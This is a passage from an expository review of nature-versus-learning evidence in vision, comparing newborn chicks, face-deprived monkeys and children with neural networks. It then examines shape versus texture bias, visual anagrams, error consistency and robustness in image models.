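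This is another case of two rules that fit the same data. During the first week, a chick would behave the same whether it had learned to stay near a particular object or near anything resembling a particular picture. The rules predict different behavior only in the second week, when most chicks stayed near the object. They had never seen its other sides before, so their preference must depend partly on how chicks learn.

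### Networks in a copy of the chamber

In *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021) rebuilt the chamber in a video-game engine. A simulated chick with a camera on its head moved through the chamber at random, and they kept 10,000 small images for each of the four rearing conditions. They trained a separate convolutional network on each set, which showed one object from one range of viewpoints.

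The networks learned without labels. One of the training methods, SimCLR, makes two altered copies of each picture by cropping it, flipping it or changing its colours. If the network gives the copies the features z₁ and z₂, training reduces

L = −log [ exp(s(z₁, z₂)/τ) / Σ_k exp(s(z₁, z_k)/τ) ]

where s measures similarity, τ is a constant, and the sum covers z₂ and the features of the other pictures in the same batch. L is small when the two copies resemble each other more than they resemble anything else. In this chamber everything else is the same object, so SimCLR was learning to tell apart different views of it, which seems a poor preparation for recognising it from all sides. A related method, BYOL, only pulls the copies together.

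To test a network, Lee and colleagues froze it and trained a linear read-out to classify the object from the network's features. They trained the read-out on 10, 2 or 1 of the 12 viewpoint ranges and tested it on the rest. With 10 ranges, every training method did at least as well as the chicks. With one or two, SimCLR and BYOL still did about as well as the chicks. A network trained with labels on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs, beat the chicks by only 4.9 percentage points when the read-out was trained on one range.

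*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* reports the same success for vision transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks. The transformers were trained to give similar features to frames seen close together in time, because such frames usually show the same thing. As the object rocks or the viewer moves, neighbouring frames show slightly different angles, and the network learns to ignore the difference. The method still assumes that the world changes slowly, but this bias is very general, and a chick's brain could easily share it.

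### How even is the comparison?

Lee and colleagues suggest that the networks needed less data than the chicks, but the totals are close when repeated presentations are counted. They assume that a brain learns from one "image" every 100 milliseconds, which gives a chick 864,000 in its first 24 hours, compared with the network's 10,000. But the network went through its images 500 times with new random alterations, for a total of 5 million presentations. At ten images a second, a chick that never slept would receive about 6 million in a week. The chick's images are also highly repetitive, since the object repeats its whole movement every 60 images.

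Altering the images also gives the network knowledge that came from the engineers and was not in the pictures from the chamber. With cropping, the network learns that an object remains the same when it shifts or changes size, and with flipping, it learns that mirror images are equivalent. Lee and colleagues reply that a chick produces its own variety by moving its body. Movement does change an object's position and size in the chick's view, but it does not produce mirror images.

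The read-out is a larger difference between the chicks and the networks. Even in the hardest condition, the read-out was trained on 1,000 labelled pictures of each object. The chick had no labels and had never seen the second object before the test. It also had to act on what it recognised, and a chick may recognise its object but still walk to the other end of the chamber. A read-out's results don't depend on this kind of behaviour. The networks' results are good evidence that one object contains enough information to learn features that hold across viewpoints, but they don't show that a network would learn to use those features by itself.

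### Networks that choose their own views

Pak and colleagues removed the read-out by giving the network a body. Their artificial chicks moved around the simulated chamber, chose where to look, and learned from what they saw. The researchers tested them as Wood had tested real chicks, by measuring which screen they approached. They raised 312 artificial chicks, 26 for each combination of four rearing conditions and three learning methods.

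| | Real chicks | Artificial chicks |
|---|---|---|
| Average time near own object, with the other screen blank | 88% | 59% |
| Individuals that came to prefer their own object to a blank screen | 100% | 37% |
| Individuals that recognised it across new viewpoints | 87% | 5% |

About a fifth of the artificial chicks reliably preferred the wrong object, the one that looked more like their training pictures. Some of the 5 per cent that succeeded may have done so by chance. If Pak and colleagues judged each artificial chick at the usual 5 per cent significance level, between 2.5 and 5 per cent would pass by chance, depending on whether the test was two-sided or one-sided.

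Vision alone does not explain the gap. To give the artificial chicks a reason to move, all three learning methods rewarded them for seeing something new, whereas a real chick that is imprinting stays close to what it already knows. After a week with one object, a chick that seeks novelty has little reason to approach that object and some reason to approach the other one. The networks were also small, with two convolutional layers, and trained for a million steps, or about 28 hours at ten steps a second. Since Lee's networks learned usable features from similar chambers, it is plausible that the artificial chicks mainly lacked the right motive, which in a real chick is part of the evolved prior.

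In 2024, Wood's laboratory reported a related test in which chicks saw one object against one background and then had to recognise it against others. All the chicks succeeded, but none of the artificial chicks did, because they had learned the object and its background together. The background was a shortcut because it always appeared with the object during training. A chick's bias towards treating an object as separate from its background is useful because one week in one chamber provides no evidence that the two are separate.

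### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Matched rearing can also remove one kind of experience and leave the rest. In adult monkeys, inferior temporal cortex contains several face patches, small areas that respond more to faces than to other things. For *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues (2017) scanned four young macaques repeatedly and found that these patches became stable at about 200 days of age. At one month, the same areas already responded more to films of monkeys than to films of scenery, but they responded about as strongly when the researchers pixelated the faces. The areas then became selective for faces mainly because their response to everything else declined.

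In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) hand-raised three macaques whose human caregivers wore welders' masks. The monkeys had toys, moving furry surrogates and several play sessions a day, and could hear and smell other monkeys behind a curtain. They saw faces only in some of the test pictures, and not before the age of three months. Scans showed that their face patches were weak, inconsistent or absent. The deficit was specific to faces, since the areas for hands, bodies and scenes were in their usual places and the hand areas were if anything larger than normal.

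The monkeys' gaze showed a similar pattern when Arcaro and colleagues gave them photographs that contained both faces and hands. All four normally raised monkeys looked more at the faces, and all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. Arcaro and colleagues conclude that infants learn to look at faces because faces normally reward their attention, and that hands reward it instead when all the infant's carers wear masks.

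Later experience did not fully undo the effect. *The role of early visual experience on facial expression and identity tuning* (Sharma and Livingstone, 2025) tested three such monkeys, which had been seeing faces for two, three and five years. Only the one with five years' experience had lost its preference for hands. In all three, neurons in inferior temporal cortex responded to a mixture of faces and hands. The researchers could not decode from these neurons which monkey a picture showed or whether it was making a threat, but they could decode both in normally raised monkeys. For macaques, the timing of visual experience evidently matters as well as the amount.

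### A preference without a face region

An earlier study, *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces* (Sugita, 2008), reported what looks like the opposite of Arcaro's result. Sugita raised infant monkeys for 6 to 24 months without letting them see a face. When the monkeys first saw photographs, they preferred human and monkey faces and could tell individual faces apart. After a month with either humans or monkeys, they could readily distinguish only the faces of that species, and had great difficulty regaining the ability for the other.

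Reviewers disagree about what Sugita's result shows. Sgadò, Pross and colleagues (2024), in *Face processing in animal models*, cite it as evidence of an inborn response to faces that experience later narrows. Arcaro and colleagues point out that neither the deprived monkeys' preference for faces over objects nor their ability to tell faces apart was statistically significant, although both were significant in normally raised monkeys. This weakens Sugita's result but doesn't reverse it. A small group can have a real preference that fails to reach significance, and finding a significant result in one group but not the other doesn't by itself show that the groups differ.

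The two experiments also tested different preferences. Sugita's compared faces with objects, while Arcaro's mainly compared faces with hands, which were the most interesting things its monkeys had ever seen. A year of experience with hands could easily outweigh a mild preference for faces. The monkeys also belonged to different species, Japanese macaques in Sugita's study and rhesus macaques in Arcaro's.

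Age at testing may matter most. Arcaro and colleagues did not test their deprived monkeys before 90 days, to avoid exposing them to faces. If macaques, like newborn babies, have an early bias toward faces, and it fades without exposure to them, it could have disappeared by then. Sgadò and colleagues cite a study that found signs of a coarse preference at three weeks in rhesus macaques raised without seeing faces. Arcaro and colleagues anticipate the argument that an early bias faded, and answer that a predisposition that needs exposure to faces to survive is weak and hard to distinguish from learning.

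It is weak, but it could still direct the eyes to faces while the cortex learns about them. Livingstone, Arcaro and Schade take a similar view in *Cortex Is Cortex*, suggesting that very early looking at faces comes from a structure beneath the cortex that responds more strongly to the upper part of the visual field and has no template of a face. The simplest reading of both experiments is that monkeys inherit at most a rough tendency to look towards faces, and that they develop face patches only if they see faces.

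### What the cortex has before it sees

Face patches appear in much the same place in every normally raised monkey, which is hard to explain by experience alone. Arcaro and Livingstone (2024), in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, propose that newborns inherit a map of the visual field instead of a face detector. From birth, neighbouring points in the visual field connect to neighbouring points in the cortex, all the way up to inferior temporal cortex. Neurons that serve the centre of gaze respond to small areas of the image, called receptive fields, and so favour small, curved shapes. Neurons that serve the edges of the visual field favour large shapes and straight lines.

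When an infant looks straight at faces, their small, curved features repeatedly fall on the central part of this map. Connections that are often active together grow stronger and others weaken, so the area comes to respond to faces more than to anything else. Scenes fill the edges of the visual field, so areas for scenes form elsewhere. The same process explains areas for things that didn't exist while the visual system was evolving. People who can read have an area for text in a consistent place, and monkeys that learned to distinguish printed symbols when young developed areas for them.

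One finding fits this account less easily. *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity* reports that people blind from birth have a region that responds selectively to faces when they explore 3D-printed ones by touch, in the same part of the brain as the face area of sighted people. The region can't have acquired this response from images. However, blind people have touched faces and know how much faces matter, whereas the monkeys' carers hid their faces, so the region might need experience of faces through some sense, but not necessarily sight. Researchers who favour inborn specialisation suggest that the region's connections to areas involved in social life determine its position.

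### Networks without faces, and without training

Researchers can easily remove faces from a network's training set, which they cannot do with a child's experience. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained AlexNet on photographs after discarding all those that contained faces. The network categorised faces and told them apart without significant deficits. Some of its units responded selectively to faces, though less exclusively than in a network with normal training.

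The loss of exclusiveness resembles the mixed responses to faces and hands in Sharma and Livingstone's monkeys, but the network distinguished individuals and those monkeys' neurons did not. The network was trained on a far greater variety of things than a laboratory monkey sees, and some of the features it learned from them probably also work for faces. The measurements also differ, because a face patch is a cluster of hundreds of thousands of neurons and a scan can miss selective neurons that are scattered. Researchers can find a network's selective units even if they are far apart.

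Face selectivity doesn't require training. In 2021, Seungdae Baek, Se-Bum Paik and colleagues reported that networks with random weights contain units that respond more to faces than to other pictures, and that a simple classifier can use these units to detect faces. They also found units selective for various other objects, so the untrained networks aren't specialized for faces. A large network of random filters computes many combinations of edges and blobs, and some will happen to match faces.

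A face-selective unit, in a network or a newborn brain, therefore does not show that anything prepared the system for faces in particular. Behaviour is stronger evidence. A chick hatched in the dark approaches a face-like pattern without being taught, while an untrained network's face units have no effect until someone fits a classifier to them. Evolution also gave the chick the connection between detecting the pattern and walking towards it.

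### Video from a child's head

A child's experience matters most for comparison with people. Researchers can't control it as strictly as a chick's or a monkey's, but they can record some of it with a camera on the child's head. In 2024, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake reported training networks without labels on about 200 hours of such video from one child. On average, the best reached about 70 per cent of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet. The networks were built without special assumptions about objects or people, so a network can learn a fair amount of what is useful for recognition from a child's view. But the researchers still needed labelled examples to test them, as with Lee's networks and the chicks.

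BabyView, a newer collection, has 868 hours of video from 34 children aged about five months to five years. At ten waking hours a day, that is nearly three months of experience. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) used it in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* to train a network that needs no labelled examples for training or for its tests.

The network, the Zero-shot World Model, receives two frames of video between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart. It sees the whole of the first frame, f₁, but only a tenth of the second, f₂, and has to fill in the rest. Each frame consists of 1,024 patches, so it gets about 102 patches of the second frame, chosen at random. Training reduces the squared error

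‖f₂ − Ψ(f₁, m(f₂))‖²

where m(f₂) is the visible tenth and Ψ is the network. A few scattered patches are not enough to work out what the things in the picture look like, so the network has to take their appearance from the first frame. The patches are enough to show how things have moved, since a patch of red sleeve that has shifted to the left suggests that the arm has too. In a test on 100 videos, revealing a tenth of the patches removed 90 per cent of the prediction error. Training in this way separates appearance from movement, as Han's Motion Perceiver did by design.

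### Asking by small changes

After training, the researchers probe the network by altering its input slightly and comparing its predictions with and without the change. To find where a point has gone, they add a small mark to it in the first frame and see where the mark appears in the predicted second frame. To estimate distance, they track points in this way between the views from two side-by-side cameras, because near things shift more than distant ones. To outline an object in a single picture, they move one small patch of it, have the network predict the rest, and count whatever moves in the prediction as the object. If the patch is on a cup, the whole cup should move with it and the table should stay where it is.

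The version trained on BabyView did well on several standard tests:

- At tracking points in real videos, it was competitive with systems that had trained on labelled movement. On computer-generated videos, it was slightly worse than they were.
- It judged which of two points was further away with over 90 per cent accuracy. This was about as good as systems designed to estimate depth, but those had to manage with a single view.
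- At outlining objects, it matched some systems that had learned from outlines drawn by people, but not the best one, SAM2.
- When a hand pushed, lifted or pulled things, it predicted the result correctly in nearly every case in almost all categories.

The last result is less impressive than it sounds. A prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real second frame than the first frame was, so the network only had to beat a prediction of no change. The researchers also showed the network where the hand would end up.

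Aw and colleagues then trained the network on 132 hours of video from a single child, about 13 days of waking life, and it did nearly as well on most tests. This held even when the network was trained on each clip only once, in the order the child experienced them, apart from some shuffling within spans of a day or less. That answers an objection to V-JEPA, which was trained on its smallest set of videos many times. On the physics test, a version of V-JEPA 2 trained on BabyView did much worse than the standard version, while the Zero-shot World Model did only slightly worse when trained on children's video instead.

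### What the tests leave out

The Zero-shot World Model compares only two frames, less than half a second apart, so it can't remember something that has gone out of sight. Aw and colleagues say this is why their physics test does not cover object permanence. The drawbridge experiment and most other evidence for core knowledge depend on hidden objects, so the network has not yet matched the abilities that made psychologists suspect inborn knowledge. Xu and Cai did test violations of expectation, using a V-JEPA model trained on BabyView for the equivalent of 1,500 hours of viewing, but that model can't be queried in the ways the Zero-shot World Model can. The Zero-shot World Model also has no names or categories for things, and it predicts a blur when the future is uncertain.

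The comparison doesn't include children either. Aw and colleagues assume that people would do almost perfectly on such everyday tasks, and use systems trained with labels as a substitute. During training, the ability to judge depth appeared first and the ability to outline objects last, but they warn that this order partly reflects the difficulty of the tests.

The recordings contain some of the child's knowledge. The single child was 9 to 30 months old, well past the age at which infants show surprise at impossible events. A child of that age turns its head towards people, picks things up, and brings them close enough to fill the view, and a camera on its head records the results of these choices. In the chick experiments, by contrast, a simulated chick that moved at random collected the pictures. Researchers could find out how much a child's choices contribute by comparing head-camera video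 with video of the same homes from a camera that moved without regard to what was interesting.

### Is the design a prior?

The network starts with random weights and learns everything about how things look and move from video. Aw and colleagues still call their position "architectural nativism". They count the architecture, the learning method and the methods of questioning as inborn, and suggest that evolution could have supplied equivalents as fixed circuits. Such circuits would be compact enough to fit through Zador's genomic bottleneck because they contain procedures and no facts about particular objects.

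The network's performance depended on both how the researchers hid parts of the video frames during training and how they queried it afterward. When they hid equal shares of both frames, instead of showing all of one and a tenth of the other, the network did substantially worse, even though it trained on the same children's video. When they kept the original training but queried the network with a standard method that matches similar features between pictures, it was only about as good as other networks trained without labels. It was better than DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2 at tracking and depth, and worse than DINOv3 at outlining objects.

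Here a well-chosen prior made a small amount of data sufficient, as learning theory predicts, so data did not replace the prior. The prior is much less specific than a face template or a list of principles about objects, which counts against the view that infants need detailed inborn knowledge to see depth, movement and whole objects. But it still includes an assumption about objects. The procedure for outlining them uses the common-fate rule, that whatever moves together is one object, which four-month-olds also seem to apply to a rod behind a block. The researchers supplied this rule, and the network learned from video which parts of a scene move together.

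## Do models rely on texture where people rely on shape?

A still photograph contains no movement to separate an object from its background, so a viewer has to recognise the object by its shape, texture or colour. These cues usually indicate the same object, as a zebra's outline and stripes do. Researchers test which cue a viewer relies on with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

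### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made such images with neural style transfer, a method that relies on a network already trained on photographs. Each filter i in a layer of this network gives a response F_i(p) at every position p in a picture. To copy the shape of a cat, the new picture has to produce much the same responses in the same positions as a photograph of a cat. To copy the texture of elephant skin, it has to match the elephant photograph on the sums

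G_ij = Σ_p F_i(p) F_j(p)

which measure how strongly filters i and j respond together. Each sum covers the whole picture, so it depends on which features occur together but not on where they occur. The program adjusts the pixels until the picture meets both requirements as well as it can.

The researchers used 160 photographs of single objects and 48 photographs of textures, from 16 categories such as cat, car and clock. Bottles have no distinctive surface, so the "bottle texture" was a picture crowded with bottles. The researchers made 1,280 images from these photographs, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers gave them instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture and told them there was no right or wrong answer.

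The usual score is the shape bias, the share of shape-or-texture answers that follow the shape:

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

Suppose a model gives 40 shape answers, 20 texture answers and 40 answers that match neither. Its shape bias is 40/60, or 0.67, and the other 40 answers don't affect it.

People had a shape bias of 0.96. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network trained on ImageNet, scored 0.22, and three other networks scored between 0.17 and 0.43. Another ten people, told to ignore the shape and choose the texture, still had a substantial shape bias.

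### Training on paintings

The texture bias could have come from the networks' design or from their training images. To find out which, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every image in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting and kept the original label. Texture no longer indicated the correct label, but shape was mostly preserved. The same ResNet-50 design, trained on these stylised images, had a shape bias of 0.81.

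These images serve the same purpose as the striped leopards in the earlier example. To test how much shape information is needed to classify ordinary photographs, the researchers used a network whose features each covered at most 9 by 9 pixels. Its top five guesses included the correct label for 70 per cent of ordinary images but only 10 per cent of stylised ones. For an unrestricted ResNet-50, the figures were 93 and 79 per cent. Training on ordinary photographs therefore does little to make a network learn whole shapes, because tiny patches are enough to classify most of them.

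Here, the training data changed the network's preference without a change to its design, but only because the researchers knew which cue to make useless.

Less drastic changes to the images also help. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that distorting colours and adding noise or blur during training substantially reduced texture bias, while random cropping increased it. Cropping may have this effect because it often cuts through an object's outline but leaves plenty of its surface. By applying these findings, the researchers trained networks that usually chose shape over texture without seeing any stylised images. Of the possible causes of texture bias they examined, they found that training data mattered most.

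Larger models trained on more images came closer to people in relying on shape. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reported a shape bias of 0.87 for its largest model, a record at the time. But greater size does not reliably increase shape bias. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) compared versions of CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with their captions. One version with 8 billion parameters was more accurate than a related version with 5 billion but had a lower shape bias. Versions built on convolutional networks also had a lower shape bias than those built on vision transformers, so learning from captions does not by itself ensure a high shape bias.

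The same study tested whether the wording of the question could influence vision-language models. Asking for the texture often changed their answers, while asking for the shape had less effect. People, by contrast, find it hard to ignore the shape even when they try.

### Is the score measuring a preference?

The shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how well a model recognises either cue. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a model that picks the shape on 8 per cent of images and the texture on 2 per cent. Its shape bias is 0.8, the same as for a model that picks them on 80 and 20 per cent. The score can also rise because a model gets worse at recognising textures. When the researchers stored networks' weights with fewer and fewer bits, the networks became less accurate, but their shape bias on the old images went up.

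Another problem is that people agree less about the textures in the images than about the shapes. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify either the shape or the texture in a sample of the images. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 if they agree completely. Kappa was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures. If people can't agree on what the texture is, their choice of the shape is weak evidence that they prefer shape.

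Kim and colleagues therefore built a new test, REFINED-BIAS, with 6,000 images from 20 categories. Half the categories have a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and half a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. Agreement rose to 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures. The test also uses a model's full ranking of possible answers, giving a score of 1 if the correct label comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. ResNet-50's texture preference fell from 0.77 on the old images to 0.49, almost exactly even, on the new ones.

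The new test better measures what a model can recognise, but it is less clear that it measures a preference. It scores shape and texture on separate categories of object, so a model could recognise both equally well and still follow the texture whenever the two conflict. The researchers also judged their test partly by whether it gave the results they expected, such as a higher shape preference after training designed to produce one. Its agreement with those expectations is therefore less informative.

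### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, weaken one cue and measure how much accuracy remains, rather than using images with conflicting cues. They object that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives texture more space than shape. They also suspect that the icons encouraged people to match outlines, so they use written category names instead.

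The researchers disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid of squares and shuffling the squares. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. Twenty people and a dozen networks classified 800 pictures in their original and altered versions. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | Shuffled, 3 × 3 squares | Shuffled, 6 × 6 squares | Surfaces smoothed | Colour removed |
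|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ResNet-50 with basic training lost most of its accuracy when the researchers cut images into squares about 37 pixels wide and shuffled them. Each square kept its original texture, so a network that used only fine texture should have lost much less. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. The modern training method lasts longer and alters the images more. It more than doubled the share of accuracy that ResNet-50 kept, though CLIP came closest to people.

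However, the comparison between shape and texture is uneven. By the researchers' measures, shuffling 6 by 6 squares left about 18 per cent of the shape information, while smoothing left about 52 per cent of the texture. Smoothing would probably do less damage for that reason alone. Shuffling also creates straight edges that were absent from the networks' training data. In addition, most of the 800 pictures were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence.

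Some of the disagreement with the 2018 study is about definitions. Burgert and colleagues count an eye surrounded by fur as a local shape, but style transfer can copy it as part of a texture. In both experiments, the older networks could be recognising small pieces of an object without using how the pieces fit together.

### The same pieces in a different order

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, directly tested the role of arrangement. They made sets of 16 square pieces that form one object, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different object, such as an elephant, in another. An image generator made each pair by gradually removing noise from a picture, applying the corrections needed for both arrangements at every step.

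A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both objects. There are nine categories, so guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 81. Texture can't help it tell the objects apart, because both pictures contain exactly the same pieces.

Two vision transformers of the same size and about equal accuracy on ImageNet scored very differently. The one trained on labelled photographs got 24 per cent of the pairs right, while SigLIP, trained on images with captions, got 78 per cent. Captions are not essential for a high score, since versions of DINOv2, which learns without labels or captions, were also among the best of the 86 models. The highest scores were close to the human score.

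Networks restricted to small patches scored 6 per cent or less, so clues at the joins between pieces can't explain the good results. The best models seem to combine information from distant parts of the picture. When Doshi and colleagues let each patch in DINOv2's middle layers exchange information only with nearby patches, the score fell sharply, but it hardly changed when they blocked the nearby patches and kept the distant ones.

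Stylised training greatly raises shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. A network can evidently learn to disregard texture without learning how the parts of an object fit together. It is less clear what teaches a network to use that arrangement. SigLIP and DINOv2 trained on far more images than ImageNet contains, so their success could come from the amount of data, the training method, or both.

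### Do models and people make the same mistakes?

Two viewers with the same shape bias may still have trouble with different images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, give a formula for the error consistency mentioned earlier. Let c_obs be the share of images on which two viewers are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected share is

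c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

They divide the agreement above this level by the most that could lie above it:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

If two viewers have accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, by chance they would both be right on 0.72 of the images and both wrong on 0.02, so c_exp is 0.74. If they agree on 0.80, κ is 0.06/0.26, or 0.23. Their κ could never reach 1, because one makes twice as many mistakes as the other. Even if the better viewer were wrong only on images the other also got wrong, they would agree on 0.90 of the images, and κ would be 0.62.

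Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.33 on the cue-conflict images, compared with 0.07 between people and ResNet-50. CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections modelled on the primate visual system, had no higher κ with people, but its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.71. Sixteen convolutional networks with different designs all made similar mistakes, perhaps because they were trained on ImageNet. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, a 2021 follow-up, compared newer models with people and found that even the more robust ones erred on different images than people did.

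### Silhouettes in 2026

In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models in August 2026 on 80 of the silhouettes from the 2018 study. A silhouette is entirely black, so it has no surface texture and a viewer has to recognise the object from its outline. They compared the models with the ten people who had taken the original test.

Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than people. Four of those also matched the average error consistency between two people.

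| | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85% | 0.49 |
| CLIP | 75% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 0.33 |

More accurate models did not reliably make more human-like errors. Claude Opus 4.7 was slightly more accurate than Opus 4.6, but its mistakes were much less like people's. Opus 4.6's κ of 0.59 does not mean that its errors resemble people's more than another person's would, because the confidence interval includes 0.49 and κ between individual people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81.

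The models' lead is less certain than the count of 34 makes it look. The test had just 80 images, and only about a dozen models had a 95 per cent confidence interval entirely above human accuracy. Nine of the 34 were image networks that can't answer in words, so the researchers gave them a simple read-out based on other labelled silhouettes. In 2020, convolutional networks without this help averaged 54 per cent on the full set of 160, against 75 per cent for people. The people also saw each silhouette for only a fifth of a second. Because the silhouettes had been public for years, some of the newer models may have trained on them.

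Even so, most of the models that answered in words did well without a special read-out. Such models can now recognise common objects without texture, whichever cue they prefer when shape and texture conflict.

### Is shape bias evolved?

The adults in these experiments had been naming objects for about twenty years, so their preference for shape could have been learned. In 1988, Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed people an unfamiliar object, gave it a made-up name, and asked which other objects shared it. Two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults all gave more weight to shape than to size or texture. The bias grew with age, and in young children it was much stronger when the question involved a name than when they only had to put similar things together.

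In a study published in 2004, Lisa Gershkoff-Stowe and Linda Smith followed children through roughly their first hundred nouns and found that their attention to shape increased as their vocabulary grew. This could mean that learning nouns teaches children to attend to shape, or that attending to shape helps them learn nouns. An experiment that Smith and colleagues published in 2002 suggests that both are true. Over seven weeks, they taught 17-month-olds names for made-up categories, each consisting of objects with the same shape. The children then used shape to extend new names to new objects, which untrained children of that age did not do. They also learned nouns faster outside the laboratory.

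Learning nouns resembles training on stylised images. A child hears the word "cup" for cups made of glass, plastic and steel, so the name goes with the shape while the surface varies. Early nouns could provide the conflicting examples that ordinary photographs lack. Lukas Huber, Robert Geirhos and Felix Wichmann reported in 2023 that children, like adults, relied heavily on shape when they recognised objects in pictures. Their youngest participants were four, and most children know many nouns by that age.

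Words can't be the whole explanation, because infants use shape before they can talk. In 1999, Teresa Wilcox showed infants one object going behind a screen and a different object coming out, with the screen too narrow to hide both. At four and a half months, infants looked longer, which suggests surprise, if the objects differed in shape or size. They did not respond to a difference in pattern until seven and a half months, or in colour until eleven and a half.

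As with hidden objects, infants of four and a half months could already have learned this from what they see. Their eyesight is still too blurred to pick up much fine texture, which may also lead them to favour shape. Some researchers imitate this blur by removing fine detail from a network's early training images. Shape bias is therefore much weaker evidence of an evolved prior than the attraction to moving dots in a chick hatched in the dark. Infants may inherit a tendency to use shape, but the adult figure of 0.96 also reflects years of looking and naming. A model that scores lower may lack some of that experience rather than anything inborn.

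### Does shape bias make vision more robust?

Noise, rain and snow change the surface of an object in a picture more than its outline. Geirhos and colleagues therefore argued in 2018 that relying on shape makes vision more robust. Their network trained on stylised images coped better than an ordinary one with everything in their main test except blur, although it had trained on none of the distortions.

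Their results are less favourable on ImageNet-C, a benchmark that simulates 15 kinds of image damage, including noise, blur and bad weather. The ordinary network had an error score of 76.7, where lower is better. The network trained only on stylised images scored 77.3, despite its much higher shape bias. It did better on noise and worse on most kinds of blur. Training on both ordinary and stylised images reduced the error to 69.3. The network trained only on stylised images was also much less accurate on undamaged photographs, which may have hidden some gain in robustness.

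Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, tested whether shape bias itself was responsible by raising it in another way. They converted photographs into edge drawings, which keep the shape and remove the texture. They trained networks on these drawings, on stylised photographs or on combinations of the two, then trained each network further with ordinary photographs included. All the networks were about equally accurate on undamaged pictures. The table gives the networks' answers to 100 cue-conflict images and their average accuracy on the kinds of damage in ImageNet-C.

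| Special training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 0.22 | 65% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 0.94 | 78% |
| Edge drawings | 46 | 15 | 0.75 | 62% |
| Stylised edge drawings | 55 | 6 | 0.90 | 72% |
| Edge drawings, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 0.93 | 72% |
| Stylised edge drawings blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 0.63 | 79% |

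In Mummadi and colleagues' comparison of networks, robustness does not closely follow shape bias, whether measured by the number of shape answers or by the usual ratio. Training on edge drawings more than tripled the shape bias, but accuracy on damaged images fell slightly. The most robust network had the lowest shape bias of the five with special training. Mummadi and colleagues rank the networks by number of shape answers, which puts edge drawings ahead of stylised photographs, while the usual ratio reverses that order.

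All four networks trained on some kind of stylised image were more robust than the two that were not. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that robustness comes from training on objects in many styles, and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. Styles taken from other photographs worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings.

They also took a network trained on ordinary photographs, kept its filters fixed, and retrained only the settings that scale and shift the filters' responses. Retraining these settings on blurred images raised the network's accuracy on such images from 43 to 77 per cent. Retraining them on stylised images raised its shape answers to 400 cue-conflict images from 63 to 130. Ordinary photographs had therefore already taught the network much of what it needed, but its answers depended too little on those features.

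*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) examined a wider range of training methods and found that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts how well a network generalises. How well a network uses the arrangement of parts may be a better predictor. Across the models that Doshi and colleagues tested, the anagram score correlated at 0.81 with robustness to noise, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. But those models also differ in design and in the amount of training data, and either could improve both the anagram score and robustness. To test whether using arrangement makes a network more robust, researchers would have to change that ability alone, as Mummadi and colleagues tried to do for shape bias.

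## Has web-scale training closed the robustness gap with people?

The models that cope best with damaged images have usually also trained on the most images. Many newer models learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images scraped from the web, and on some benchmarks they now do better than people. They may have learned to handle unfamiliar images, or the web may be so varied that the benchmark images are no longer unfamiliar to them.

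### How a robustness benchmark works

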